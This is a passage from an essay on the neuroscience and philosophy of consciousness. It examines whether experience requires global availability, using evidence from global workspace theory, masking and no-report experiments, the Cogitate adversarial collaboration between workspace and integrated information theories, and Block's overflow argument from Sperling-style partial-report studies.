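Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, found a similar threshold for duration in a much more detailed simulation. They modelled columns of individual neurons at four levels of a hierarchy, with two competing representations at each level. In a single column, activity did not last much longer than the stimulus. When they connected the columns over long distances, very brief stimuli produced a brief pulse of activity, but stimuli longer than a critical duration set off activity that lasted much longer. The first wave of activity travelled up the hierarchy through fast connections, and slower connections then carried feedback down.

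In this kind of model, the threshold for ignition also depends on the network's activity before the stimulus. Wakefulness brings the network closer to ignition, and spontaneous activity can ignite it without any stimulus. Dehaene and his colleagues use this to explain why someone sees a faint flash on one trial and misses an identical flash on the next.

The toy equation leaves out competition and broadcast, which are both essential to the theory. Because nothing competes with x, high activity never gives way to a new content. The equation also includes no systems that receive x, and a group of neurons could keep itself active in this way without sending its information to speech, memory or planning. For ignition to provide global access, the active neurons must have connections that reach those systems.

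### What happens to a flashed word

Suppose the word "lemon" appears briefly on a screen in front of someone who is looking out for it. On the workspace theory, the main events happen at roughly these times:

- During the first 200 milliseconds, activity spreads forward through the visual system, which begins to identify the letters and the word. This early activity can be fully intact even when the person will never see the word.
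- Between about 200 and 300 milliseconds, the activity either ignites the workspace or starts to fade. If it ignites, it spreads strongly to the prefrontal and parietal cortex and becomes stronger in the visual areas too.
- From about 300 milliseconds, the word is available to many systems. The person can say it, compare it with another word or remember it for later, and she can hold it in mind for as long as she keeps attending to it.

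The delay between a stimulus and consciousness of it varies. Mashour and colleagues report that ignition can come much later than 300 milliseconds when another task occupies the person's attention. In some experiments, a cue given as late as 900 milliseconds after a faint flash has led people to see the flash in retrospect.

An experimenter can keep the word from becoming conscious by showing another pattern, called a mask, straight after it. Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007) report in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness* that people see a flashed stimulus only if more than about 50 milliseconds pass before the mask appears. Workspace theorists connect this threshold with the time the brain needs to establish recurrent activity. Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009) explain in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* that a mask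 reduces or interrupts the later activity but leaves the first forward wave largely unaffected. The brain can still process the meaning of a masked word and begin to prepare a response to it.

Distraction can also keep the word out of consciousness. If the person is still dealing with an earlier target, "lemon" may produce strong visual activity but fail to enter the workspace because it is occupied. In one experiment, the brain's responses to seen and unseen words were almost the same for about the first 180 milliseconds, yet people gave the unseen words the same visibility rating as a blank. The brain can keep the word in a temporary store for a few hundred milliseconds. The person sees the word late if the workspace becomes free in time, but never sees it if a mask erases the store first.

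In *Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing*, Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues (2006) combined these cases in a classification based on the strength of the stimulus and whether the person attends to it:

| Stimulus | Attended? | Type of processing | What happens in the brain | Can the person report it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak or interrupted | No | Subliminal | Very little activity, which fades early | No |
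| Weak or interrupted | Yes | Subliminal | Activity may reach areas that process meaning, then fades | No |
| Strong enough | No | Preconscious | Strong activity in sensory and motor areas, but no ignition | Not yet, but she could if she attended to it in time |
| Strong enough | Yes | Conscious | Ignition and broadcast | Yes |

The classification separates attention from consciousness. Someone can attend to the place where a masked word appears, and process the word more deeply as a result, without becoming conscious of it. Attention helps a stimulus reach the threshold but doesn't guarantee that it will.

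Dehaene and colleagues also list information that stays unconscious for longer than a flashed word. Some knowledge exists only in the strength of the connections between neurons, and the brain has to turn it back into firing before the workspace can use it. Some information is spread across the firing of many neurons, with no small group representing it explicitly. The primary visual cortex responds to all the light and dark edges that make up a face, but it has no neurons that stand for the face itself. Other information is explicit, but its neurons lack two-way connections with the workspace, as may be true of the systems that control breathing and posture. Information is therefore accessible only if it is explicit in the firing of neurons that have two-way connections with the workspace. Accessible information can be broadcast, but it may still never become conscious.

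### Does the theory entail QP2?

Whether QP2 follows from the theory depends on what workspace theorists mean by "conscious". Mashour and colleagues say at the start of their review that they will mostly use the word to mean conscious access, which they define in terms of information being accessible to many processes. On this definition, the theory explains how the brain provides that access but leaves open whether there could be experience without it. QP2 is about experience, so it doesn't follow.

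But workspace theorists also make a bolder claim. Mashour and colleagues quote Dehaene and Naccache's suggestion that global availability "is what we subjectively experience as a conscious state". If this is a claim about phenomenal consciousness, QP2 follows. A state is then conscious only if the workspace broadcasts the information the state carries, and broadcast makes information directly available to the systems for global control. So a state is conscious only if the information it carries is directly available to those systems.

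The second step requires the broadcast to reach the right systems, not just many systems. Information could reach a hundred specialists and still be useless for controlling behaviour if none of them dealt with planning, speech or movement. In Baars's theory, the receivers include systems for these tasks, as well as for memory and evaluation. This step needs the same allowance for dreams that Chalmers makes, since the broadcast may reach control systems that are mostly switched off.

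Global workspace theory supports a stronger or weaker version of QP2 depending on how broadcast and experience are related. If broadcast merely accompanies experience in human brains, the theory supports QP2 only for humans, and other creatures might have experiences in some other way. Mashour and colleagues present Baars's thesis as the stronger hypothesis that wide accessibility constitutes conscious experience. If that is right, QP2 holds for every possible creature.

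QP2 does not in turn entail the workspace theory. A brain could make information directly available without a single workspace, for example through one mechanism for vision and another for hearing. Chalmers considers a "consciousness module" through which all globally available information would pass. Its parts could be scattered around the brain as long as they communicated much more intensively with each other than with the rest of the brain. He thinks the idea makes sense and that Baars's workspace would be such a module, but he finds it just as likely that the brain has several independent mechanisms of availability. If experiments showed that ignition did not have the role Dehaene gives it, that would be a problem for the neuronal workspace hypothesis, but QP2 could still be true.

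### Available but not yet broadcast

Workspace theorists and Chalmers mean slightly different things by global availability. The main postulate of Dehaene, Changeux and Naccache's *The Global Neuronal Workspace Model of Conscious Access* is that conscious access is global information availability. By this they mean that the workspace has already sent the information to many processes, which can use it or ignore it. Chalmers requires only that control systems could use the information now. Preconscious information falls between the two, because it could enter the workspace but has not yet entered it.

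Preconscious information is consistent with QP2, under which availability is necessary for experience but not sufficient. But it casts doubt on Chalmers's further claim that directly available information is always conscious.

He could reply that preconscious information is only indirectly available, because a person has to attend to it before she can use it, just as she has to recall a standing belief. This would bring his condition close to the workspace theory, since information would count as directly available only once the workspace had broadcast it. But the reply conflicts with what he says about Block's pneumatic drill. He holds that the listener experienced the noise, and that it was directly available to her, before she noticed it. If attending counts as an extra step, the noise was only indirectly available until she noticed it. Then either she did not experience it before then,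 contrary to what he says, or she experienced it without direct availability and QP2 is false.

A better reply would consider what each person can do at the time. The listener can turn her attention to the drill at any moment. The person who misses "lemon" can't turn her attention to it for the few hundred milliseconds that the earlier target occupies her workspace. The drill is therefore available now, while the word will be available only if the workspace becomes free before the word disappears. This difference gives Chalmers a reason to separate the two cases, though Dehaene and colleagues classify both as preconscious processing.

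This does not deal with every case. People sometimes fail to see a stimulus that stays at the centre of their gaze for as long as 700 milliseconds, because they are attending to something else. They might well have been able to attend to it if they had tried. Chalmers would then have to say either that they experienced it despite denying it, or that direct availability is not always enough for experience. QP2 is compatible with both answers.

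A workspace theorist can insist on actual broadcast and deny that the listener experienced the drill before she noticed it. The theorist must then explain why it seems to the listener afterwards that she had been hearing it all along. Dehaene and colleagues offer an explanation for vision that could be extended to this case. People looking at a complicated scene know that they can turn their attention to any part of it and become conscious of what is there. They mistake this ability for already seeing everything in detail. On this account, the whole scene is visible, but the viewer does not consciously see all of it.

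The workspace theorist could also suggest that the listener's attention switched briefly to the drill several times that morning. The workspace would then have broadcast the noise each time, and she would have experienced it intermittently without thinking about it or remembering each occasion. This preserves part of the intuition that she heard the drill, but not the claim that she experienced it continuously.

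Neither explanation proves that there is no experience before broadcast. Dehaene and colleagues doubt that science can yet establish whether preconscious processing comes with experience that the person cannot report. They rely on people's reports to decide what is conscious, and if someone denies seeing a stimulus, they classify it as unseen. This is a bridging principle like the one Chalmers uses, but it is stricter because it requires the person to actually report seeing the stimulus, not just to be able to.

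Chalmers calls working memory, the short-term store for the few things a person is keeping in mind, "itself an availability system", which might suggest that everything in it is conscious. Mashour and colleagues propose that only the item someone is attending to is conscious. The brain may store the others as weaker firing within local processors, or as temporary changes in the connections between neurons, with little or no firing. Someone remembering a telephone number while she looks for a pen might store it in this second way. Her brain would have to turn the stored changes back into widespread firing before she could use the number, so Chalmers can treat it like a standing belief and call it indirectly available. Weakly firing items are harder for him to classify, because their information is already active and can quickly become the focus of attention.

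Requiring broadcast is stricter than requiring availability, so an experience can be a counterexample to the workspace theory without being one to QP2. If the listener did experience the drill when its noise was available but not broadcast, the workspace theory is false as an account of experience, but QP2 is unaffected. Any experience that refuted QP2 would also count against the workspace theory.

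## What have experiments found about global broadcast and experience?

Most tests of the workspace theory use the contrastive method. An experimenter shows people the same stimulus many times, under conditions where they see it on some trials and miss it on others, and compares their brain activity between the two. Because the stimulus stays the same, a difference in brain activity should be related to seeing it. The experimenter relies on participants to report whether they saw the stimulus, so the method finds brain activity that correlates with reported seeing. Researchers need a bridging principle to draw conclusions about experience from these correlations.

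### A late split between seen and missed

The attentional blink is people's tendency to miss a target that comes within about half a second of an earlier one. In 2005, Claire Sergent, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene recorded electrical activity at the scalp while people rated how visible the second target, a word, had been. The recordings for seen and missed words diverged quickly at about 270 milliseconds, and after that several waves appeared only for seen words. One was the P3b (sometimes just called the P3), a positive wave that usually peaks between 300 and 500 milliseconds after a stimulus. For years it was workspace theorists' favourite sign of conscious access.

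Del Cul and colleagues used masks to look for the same split. Twelve people saw a digit for 16 milliseconds, and a ring of letters replaced it after a delay of 16 to 100 milliseconds. They judged whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5, then moved a cursor along a scale to show how visible it had been. The ratings bunched at the two ends of the scale, so on most trials people reported seeing the digit either clearly or not at all.

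The proportion of seen digits jumped as the delay grew from 33 to 66 milliseconds and changed little on either side. Del Cul and colleagues therefore searched for a brain wave that grew in the same way. If A(t) is the size of a wave when the mask comes after t milliseconds, their test was:

A(66) − A(33) > [A(33) − A(16)] + [A(83) − A(66)]

Only the P3 showed the jump. Some earlier waves didn't change with the delay, and others grew without jumping. When the researchers kept the delay at 50 milliseconds and sorted the trials by what people said, again only the P3 differed, starting at about 270 milliseconds. They estimated that the late activity came from a wide network of frontal, parietal and temporal areas, and from a second rise in activity in the visual areas. That second rise fits the feedback that workspace theorists expect, though scalp recordings locate activity only roughly.

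Two of their results are less clear-cut. Digits that people missed still produced a small late response, larger than the response to a mask alone. Either the late activity comes in degrees, or the average for missed digits includes a few trials on which the workspace ignited but the person still gave a low rating. Also, at delays of 50 and 66 milliseconds, people judged digits better than chance on trials when they said they had seen nothing. This resembles blindsight and does not count against QP2, because the access was apparently narrow and people reported no experience.

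### Recordings inside the brain

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy to find where their seizures start. Raphaël Gaillard and his colleagues used such electrodes in ten patients for *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*. The patients saw words for 29 milliseconds, with or without a mask afterwards, and had to say whether each word was emotionally positive or negative. With the mask, they did no better than chance.

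Masked words produced a detectable response at 43 of the 176 recording sites, and unmasked words at 121. The difference was greatest in the frontal lobe, where the number of responding sites rose from 6 to 18 out of 19. In the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, it rose from 22 to 42 out of 55. Responses to unmasked words lasted 378 milliseconds on average, compared with 60 for masked words. When words were unmasked, gamma rhythms (above 30 cycles per second) were also much stronger, distant sites synchronized in the slower beta range, and activity at one site better predicted later activity at another.

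These results fit a broadcast that reaches much of the brain and lasts for a while. But the stimuli differed between the two conditions because only one included a mask after the word, and the mask degrades visual processing at stages before conscious access. Gaillard and his colleagues acknowledged this. They also pointed out that patients could do the task only with words they saw, so some of the extra activity may come from doing the task. The study also had only 19 frontal sites, and large parts of the prefrontal cortex had no electrodes.

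Bram van Vugt and colleagues, including Dehaene, avoided the first problem in 2018 by recording from monkeys they had trained to report whether a faint stimulus was present. Reported stimuli led to strong, sustained activity in the frontal cortex, while unreported stimuli led to weaker activity that soon faded. The signal could be lost at several stages on its way from the visual cortex. The state of the brain before the stimulus also affected whether the animal reported it, as expected from the simulations of ignition.

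These experiments are good evidence that something like ignition separates stimuli that people and monkeys report from those they don't, but weaker evidence that experience needs ignition. Someone who sees a word also judges it, remembers it for a moment and prepares an answer, and the frontal cortex is involved in all of these. The late activity might therefore come from what people do with an experience they already have.

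### When nobody has to report

Michael Pitts and his colleagues tried to separate seeing from reporting by changing what people had to do. *The No-Report Paradigm*, a survey of such methods, describes their design in three phases:

1. Participants do a distracting task while an unexpected shape appears. When questioned afterwards, at least half of them say they never noticed it.
2. They do the same task again. The questions have alerted them to the shape, so they now notice it, but it still has nothing to do with their task.
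3. They do a task that concerns the shape.

The P3b and the increase in gamma activity appeared reliably only in the third phase, when the shape began to matter for the task. If they accompanied awareness, they should have appeared in the second phase.

Pitts and colleagues (2014), in *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception*, found the same pattern with masks. They separately varied whether a stimulus was visible and whether it was relevant to the task. Visible stimuli produced a negative wave over the back of the head at 200 to 240 milliseconds whether or not they were relevant, but they produced a clear P3b only when they were relevant.

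The researchers assumed that people were conscious of the irrelevant stimuli because they could easily report them when asked. They distinguished using information for an immediate report from "conscious access" in the broader sense, which they took to be present in both cases. People could therefore have used the information even though the P3b was absent. This is evidence against the P3b as a sign of conscious access, but not against QP2. Pitts and his colleagues used a criterion for consciousness close to the one in QP2, so a critic of QP2 would need a different criterion to use their result.

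That criterion is hard to apply. *Neural Correlates of Conscious Motion Perception* points to a weakness in an experiment by Pitts's group. Participants filled in a questionnaire about the irrelevant stimuli only after a block of 600 trials, so they had to generalise about things that didn't matter to them and had appeared, on average, more than five minutes earlier. A participant could truthfully answer that she had seen the shapes even if she had missed many of them.

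Michael Cohen, Pitts and their colleagues ran a tighter comparison in 2020. They used masks to control whether participants could see pictures of animals and objects. Participants reported what they saw on only half of the trials. Visible pictures produced a strong P3b when participants had to report them, and none when they didn't.

A defender of the P3b could reply that it disappears when people have nothing to report because they pay less attention and so see less well. Chen, Cheng and Hsieh (2022) tested this in *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts*. In their first experiment, participants' experience was indeed degraded when they had no report to make. In the second, degraded experience made no difference to the size of the P3b, so it does not explain why the wave disappears. The test concerns only degraded experiences, though, and doesn't rule out that people without a task miss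 some pictures altogether.

None of this shows that broadcast itself disappears when there is no report. The P3b is a sum of activity over a large part of the head, and a broadcast could be too sparse or too brief to produce it. In binocular rivalry, each eye is shown a different image, and people see one image for a while, then the other. If the images move, an experimenter can tell from people's eye movements which one they are seeing. Stefan Frässle and colleagues scanned people during rivalry in 2014 and found that frontal areas responded to the switches when people reported them, but not when they just watched. Vishal Kapoor and colleagues recorded from neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys in 2022, again without reports, and could tell from the neurons' activity which direction of motion the animal was seeing. Both results may be correct, because a brain scanner averages over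 many neurons, and the prefrontal cortex could carry the content of a perception without becoming more active overall.

Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, looked for a sign of ignition that does not depend on any particular wave. If a faint sound either ignites the workspace or fails to, the late responses to many repetitions should fall into two groups, one high and one low, whereas if processing only gets stronger or weaker, they should vary around a single middle value. The researchers found two groups, and the responses split around 250 to 300 milliseconds after the sound, even when listeners had no task. When the experimenters interrupted people at random moments to ask what they had been conscious of, the late activity also matched their answers.

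This is probably the best evidence that the late split is more than a by-product of reporting. It supports ignition as the workspace theory describes it, whether or not the P3b proves to be a marker of consciousness. But on the trials without any questions, no one knows which sounds the listeners heard, so Sergent and colleagues have to assume that the split means the same thing there as on trials with questions.

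### The Cogitate experiment

By this point researchers had run hundreds of experiments but still disagreed. According to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023), Itay Yaron, a doctoral student at Tel Aviv University, surveyed more than 400 published studies and found that he could largely predict which theory a study would support from its design alone.

The Cogitate Consortium tried to get around this. Dehaene, for the workspace theory, and Giulio Tononi, for integrated information theory, agreed in advance on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory. Tononi's theory ties experience to how strongly a network influences itself as a whole, and its supporters expect to find such a network mainly at the back of the cortex. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues,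 2023) sets out the plan. Researchers with no stake in either theory then collected and analysed the data, and reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), which Chalmers co-authored.

The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up letter shapes, one at a time. The pictures faced left, right or forward and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block the participants watched for two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object. This made other faces and objects relevant to the task, while letters and made-up letters were irrelevant. In other blocks these roles were reversed. The direction a picture faced was never relevant to the task.

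The consortium scanned the brains of 120 participants with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which locates activity well but is slow. It recorded another 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head and is fast but locates activity less precisely. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their brains. For the first two groups, it tuned its methods on a third of the data and tested the predictions on the rest.

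All the pictures were in plain view, and a separate experiment with a surprise memory test indicated that people were conscious even of those irrelevant to the task. With no missed pictures to compare with seen ones, researchers could not use the experiment to determine what makes the difference between seeing and not seeing. They could test whether the brain does what each theory predicts when someone clearly sees something, and a negative result would be hard to attribute to a weak stimulus.

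| Question | Workspace prediction | Integrated information prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about what the person sees? | The prefrontal cortex carries it | The back of the cortex carries it, and the prefrontal cortex adds nothing | Both regions carried the category of a picture; only the back reliably carried its orientation; the prefrontal cortex added nothing |
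| How does the brain keep up a perception? | A brief prefrontal response when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as the picture lasts | A prefrontal response at the start but not at the end; lasting activity at some sites at the back |
| Which areas work together? | The prefrontal cortex and areas specialised for faces or objects, briefly | Early and later visual areas, throughout | Neither pattern on the planned measure; an exploratory measure showed brief prefrontal links |

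### What reached the prefrontal cortex

To find out what information a region carried, the consortium trained a program to classify pictures from the activity there. The program learned to tell faces from objects in blocks where they didn't matter to the task, and was then tested on blocks where they did. With data from the implanted electrodes, it was right more than 95 per cent of the time using the back of the cortex and about 70 per cent using the prefrontal cortex, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The prefrontal information lasted only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds.

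The results were different for orientation, meaning whether a face was turned left, right or forward. The program could decode it from the back of the cortex, but not from the prefrontal electrodes or the prefrontal fMRI data. With prefrontal MEG its accuracy was 35 per cent, where chance was 33, and even that may have been due to signal leaking in from further back. For the electrodes, a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured the hypothesis of no orientation information by between 5 and 9 to 1. The fMRI data favoured that hypothesis in 34 to 55 per cent of prefrontal locations and were mostly inconclusive in the rest. The consortium also found no sign in the prefrontal electrodes of which particular face or object a person was looking at.

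The participants presumably saw which way each face was turned. If conscious content has to pass through the prefrontal cortex, it's odd that the region seemed to carry so little of it. Ferrante and colleagues ask whether the prefrontal cortex broadcasts only part of what we experience, such as abstract categories, and suggest its role might need to be redefined.

A more damaging possibility is that the prefrontal cortex may carry whatever information the task requires. Participants have to recognise that a picture's category is irrelevant before they can ignore the picture, and the consortium admits that it can't entirely rule out some involvement of the task with category. Orientation, which was never useful to the participants, was the feature missing from the prefrontal results. However, the consortium had no recordings from single neurons. Prefrontal neurons in Kapoor's monkeys carried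 information about the direction of motion even when the monkeys didn't have to report it, and electrodes that pool the activity of many cells could miss a code like that.

Workspace theorists could also reply that orientation never needs to be copied to the prefrontal cortex. Since sensory activity can join the workspace loop without leaving its own area, the visual cortex could hold the orientation while prefrontal neurons keep the loop going. This reply would keep the theory's claim about broadcast but give up a prediction about anatomy. It would also make broadcast harder to test, because experimenters would have to show that other systems can use the information even though there may be no copy of it where workspace neurons are most common.

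Someone looking at a face turned to the left could say so, point left, or turn her own head to match. If she could do these things, information about the face's orientation was available for global control, and it doesn't matter to QP2 whether that information went through the prefrontal cortex. A counterexample to QP2 would have to show that she experienced the orientation without being in a position to use it, and the missing prefrontal signal doesn't show that.

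### What happened when the picture disappeared

Workspace theorists had made an unusual prediction about prefrontal activity during a lasting experience. They expected a burst 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appeared, then no activity until another burst after it vanished. Replacing a face with a blank screen changes what the person is conscious of, so the workspace should register the change.

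Of 655 prefrontal recording sites, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted bursts both when it appeared and when it disappeared. The same analysis found that pattern at 10 sites in the visual cortex, so the method could detect it. A looser search found one prefrontal site that responded to both events, but at 0.15 seconds, earlier than global workspace theory allows. At the back of the cortex, 25 of 657 sites stayed active for as long as the picture was shown, as supporters of integrated information theory had predicted. However, most face-selective sites there responded only briefly, and information about a face's orientation faded after half a second, while the face was still on the screen.

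Dehaene responded when the results were presented publicly in New York in 2023, and later in comments to Quanta Magazine. He was pleased that pictures irrelevant to the task had produced ignition at the front of the brain, which he thought was the most interesting part of the experiment. He suspected that the second burst was missing because people's minds had wandered. "My claim is that consciousness became decoupled from the stimulus," he said. On this account, the workspace had nothing to update when the picture vanished because people were no longer attending to it.

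This is possible, because participants could decide whether a picture was a target soon after it appeared and had no reason to care when it went away. But a picture that vanishes after half a second leaves little time for the mind to wander. Ferrante and colleagues also regard the appearance of the blank screen as a clear change in experience that the workspace theory leaves unexplained. Anil Seth, a consciousness researcher at the University of Sussex who took no part in the study, calls the missing signal "a significant challenge" in Scientific American's *Where does consciousness come from?*. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) rejects the idea that the recordings were too insensitive, because the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly to the same pictures when they appeared. That argument doesn't count against Dehaene's explanation, which doesn't appeal to insensitivity. Researchers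 could test his explanation by asking people to press a button when a picture disappears. If he is right, the second burst should return, although the experiment would then involve a report again.

His reply would also undermine a result counted as a success for integrated information theory. If people stopped being conscious of a picture while it was still on the screen, then the brain activity that lasted as long as the picture was tracking the stimulus rather than the experience.

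The silence in the middle bears more closely on the direct access condition. Workspace theorists say that an experience can continue while the prefrontal cortex stores its content without active firing. Content stored this way, like a telephone number held silently in working memory, seems only indirectly available, so an experience that depended on such storage alone would be a problem for QP2. But the visual cortex still actively carried at least some information about the picture while it was on the screen, and a participant could presumably have said at any moment that she was looking at a face. QP2 can therefore be true of the whole 1.5 seconds, provided that control systems could use the visual activity directly. Workspace theorists have a harder choice between saying that broadcast is needed only to start an experience and saying that broadcast continues in some form the electrodes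 didn't detect.

### Signals between areas

The third prediction was about synchrony between brain areas. The planned measure was whether rhythms at two sites kept a constant timing relative to each other, and neither theory's predicted pattern appeared. The observed synchrony was early, at low frequencies, and mostly a direct response to the picture appearing. This was the most serious failure for integrated information theory, although only 12 of the implanted electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Melanie Boly, one of the theory's supporters, told the New York audience that the predicted synchrony might be missing because of limited sampling.

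The consortium then measured whether the strength of activity at two sites rose and fell together. With the implanted electrodes, it found links between the prefrontal cortex and both the face and object areas, at about the time workspace theorists had predicted. Because of this result, the workspace theory did better on this part of the contest, according to Quanta. But the second measure was exploratory, and a result found after the planned test failed deserves less weight.

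Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner, though audience members in New York who counted the green marks on the screen had thought integrated information theory was ahead. Dehaene complained that nobody had tested that theory's mathematical core, and Block pointed out that evidence favoring the back of the brain doesn't specifically support integrated information theory. Dehaene's complaint applies to both theories. The consortium says it tested the locations and timings they proposed in the brain because their mathematical and computational ideas are difficult to test directly. The workspace theory's computational idea is broadcast, which is the part of the theory closest to QP2.

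### Beneath the cortex, and in other animals

Researchers may also have focused too much on the prefrontal cortex. In 2025, Zepeng Fang and colleagues recorded from electrodes in the thalamus and prefrontal cortex of patients who were trying to detect visual stimuli. The intralaminar and medial thalamic nuclei showed earlier and stronger activity related to conscious perception than the prefrontal cortex did, and their slow rhythms seemed to drive the coordination between the two regions. Fang and colleagues concluded that these nuclei act as a gate. Baars originally placed the workspace partly in the thalamus, so his version of the theory fits this finding more easily than one in which the cortex does all the selecting. Because the patients had to report what they saw, it is hard to separate perception from what follows it, as in the earlier experiments. The finding has little bearing on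 QP2, which is neutral about the brain structures involved.

According to the University of Birmingham's *Landmark study puts leading theories of consciousness to the test*, the Cogitate Consortium was analysing a second large experiment when it published the first. Dehaene preferred the second experiment's design. Faces and objects flash up while people play a game resembling Tetris, which occasionally pauses so they can report whether they saw anything. This restores the comparison between seen and unseen stimuli that the first experiment lacked. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, have published plans to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from individual neurons much more freely than in humans.

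Recordings can show that broadcast and experience occur together, but testing whether experience needs broadcast requires inactivating part of the system. Supporters of integrated information theory predict that a person whose prefrontal cortex was inactive would still see faces, perhaps without some of their more abstract meaning. If a monkey in this condition still used what it saw in many different ways, that would count heavily against a workspace that depends on the prefrontal cortex, but the information would still be available for global control by some other route. If the monkey stopped responding, the experimenter would no longer have the usual evidence that it saw anything. Neither result would refute QP2. To test it, researchers need a reason to believe that a subject is having an experience, and that reason can't be based on what the subject can do with the experience.

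## Can there be experience without access?

Block thinks psychology and neuroscience together can supply such a reason. In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007), he argues that people experience more than they access, a claim he calls overflow. His argument begins with experiments on what people retain of a display that has just disappeared.

### Letters and rectangles

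In 1960 George Sperling showed people three rows of four letters or digits for 50 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen. They said they could see all or almost all of the characters, but they could name only about four. Sperling then played a tone just after the characters disappeared. A high tone meant they should name the top row, a medium tone the middle row and a low tone the bottom row. Now people could name three or four characters from whichever row he asked for.

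People named at least three of the four characters in the row picked by the tone. They didn't know in advance which row that would be, so they must have retained about as much of the other two rows, which makes nine to 12 characters available when the tone sounded. If they had retained only four of the 12 characters, scattered at random, the chosen row would have contained about 1.3 of them on average (4 × 4/12). An examiner uses the same reasoning when she asks about a few topics to estimate how much of the whole course a student knows.

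The benefit of the tone lasts a few hundred milliseconds at most. In 2003, Rogier Landman and colleagues found a longer-lasting effect with a less demanding task. A ring of eight rectangles appeared for half a second, then a blank screen, then a second ring in which one rectangle might have turned. A line pointed to one rectangle, and people said whether its orientation had changed.

Landman and colleagues used a standard formula to correct for guessing. Someone who has retained K of N rectangles knows the answer on a proportion K/N of trials and guesses on the rest. If she guesses "changed" with probability g, then her rate of correct "changed" answers (H) and her rate of false alarms (F) are:

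H = K/N + (1 − K/N)g

F = (1 − K/N)g

Subtracting one from the other gives K = N(H − F). With eight rectangles, for example, 75 per cent correct "changed" answers and 25 per cent false alarms mean she retained four.

When the line appeared only with the second ring, people retained about four rectangles. When it appeared with the first ring, they retained almost all eight. More importantly, when it appeared during the blank, after the first ring had gone but before the second could interfere, they retained six or seven, even 1.5 seconds after the rectangles had disappeared.

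In 2008, Ilja Sligte and colleagues found that an afterimage in the eye does not fully explain this effect. In their version of the experiment, a flash of light straight after the display removed the part of the effect that came from the retina, while a flash a second later made no difference. A patterned mask at that later point cut people's capacity to about four items. The longer-lasting record is therefore in the cortex, and after practice people could use it for up to four seconds.

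### From memory to experience

These results show that the brain briefly keeps specific information about far more than four items. They don't yet show that people experience it, since the retina also registers far more than four items and nobody thinks retinal activity is itself experience. Block gets from memory to experience as follows:

1. People say that they see all or almost all of the items, and the cues confirm that they have retained specific shapes or orientations for nearly all of them.
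2. So they experience specific shapes or orientations for more than four items.
3. The global workspace holds only about four items, so experience and access depend on at least partly different systems.
4. In the visual areas, groups of neurons compete to trigger activity at the front of the brain. Some groups lose but remain almost as active as the winners.
5. If losing groups can underlie experience, their activity explains how experience can exceed the capacity of the workspace. If experience requires workspace activity, nothing explains it.
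6. So the brain's machinery for access is probably not part of its machinery for experience.

Several kinds of experiment support the limit of four. In one, wild monkeys watched experimenters drop slices of apple into two buckets. They reliably chose four slices over three, but chose at random between three and eight, apparently because eight was too many to keep track of. As evidence for the strong but losing groups, Block cites a brain-scanning study by Sid Kouider and colleagues. Participants looked for a word in capitals and ignored a visible word in lower case. The ignored word strongly activated visual areas without triggering the frontal activity that usually goes with access.

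Block argues indirectly because of what he calls the methodological puzzle. Researchers start from experiences that people can report, so the brain activity they find could underlie experience, access or both. Block proposes choosing the theory that best explains all the evidence, as astronomers do when repeated measurements of the moon's diameter disagree. They can't check the diameter without measuring it, but they can model the moon and the measurement errors and see which combination fits. He treats people's reports as the starting point for a theory of experience, but thinks a good enough theory can later give grounds for rejecting them.

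### What did people see before the cue?

Most critics accept that the brain held specific information about all the items, but deny that people experienced it. The philosopher Rick Grush thinks much experience is generic. A word near the edge of a page looks like a word without looking like any particular word. Similarly, someone might experience 12 letters without experiencing the shape that makes one of them a K. She would be right to say she saw all the letters, and her experience would contain no more than she could report.

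Alex Byrne, David Hilbert and Susanna Siegel add that Block's argument depends on exactly what people say. He needs them to say of each rectangle that they saw it as horizontal or that they saw it as vertical. It isn't enough for them to say that they saw eight rectangles, some horizontal and some vertical.

Block replies that half a second is plenty of time to see a rectangle properly, and that people say they read the answer off an impression they had before the cue. If the cue turned a generic experience into a specific one, he would expect them to notice the change, as they would if something came into focus. He counts this only as "some evidence". In reply, Grush suggests that when people look for a detail and find it, they don't notice that it was missing before.

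Dehaene offers another way to resist Block's second step. He suggests that people mistake the ability to see any part of a scene in detail for already seeing all of it that way. Block calls this the refrigerator light illusion, after the person who thinks the light is always on because it is on whenever he looks. In reply, Block cites an experiment in which Geoffrey Loftus and David Irwin asked people more directly about their experience. The researchers showed them 12 dots and then another 12, which together filled all but one place in a five-by-five grid. People could find the empty place under almost exactly the conditions in which they said, in a separate test, that the two sets looked like a single grid. This is better evidence than a general remark about having seen everything, but 12 dots can form one or two familiar shapes, so it isn't clear that people experienced 12 separate items.

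Kouider, Vincent de Gardelle and Emmanuel Dupoux propose that people have partial awareness. On this view, people access fragments of all the letters, such as lines and curves, and take them for whole letters because they expect letters. In earlier experiments, a brief, masked GENER affected how people identified colours just as GREEN did, apparently because they had picked up some of the letters and guessed the word. Kouider and his colleagues predict that people in Sperling's task would be just as satisfied that they had seen letters if some of the characters were not real letters.

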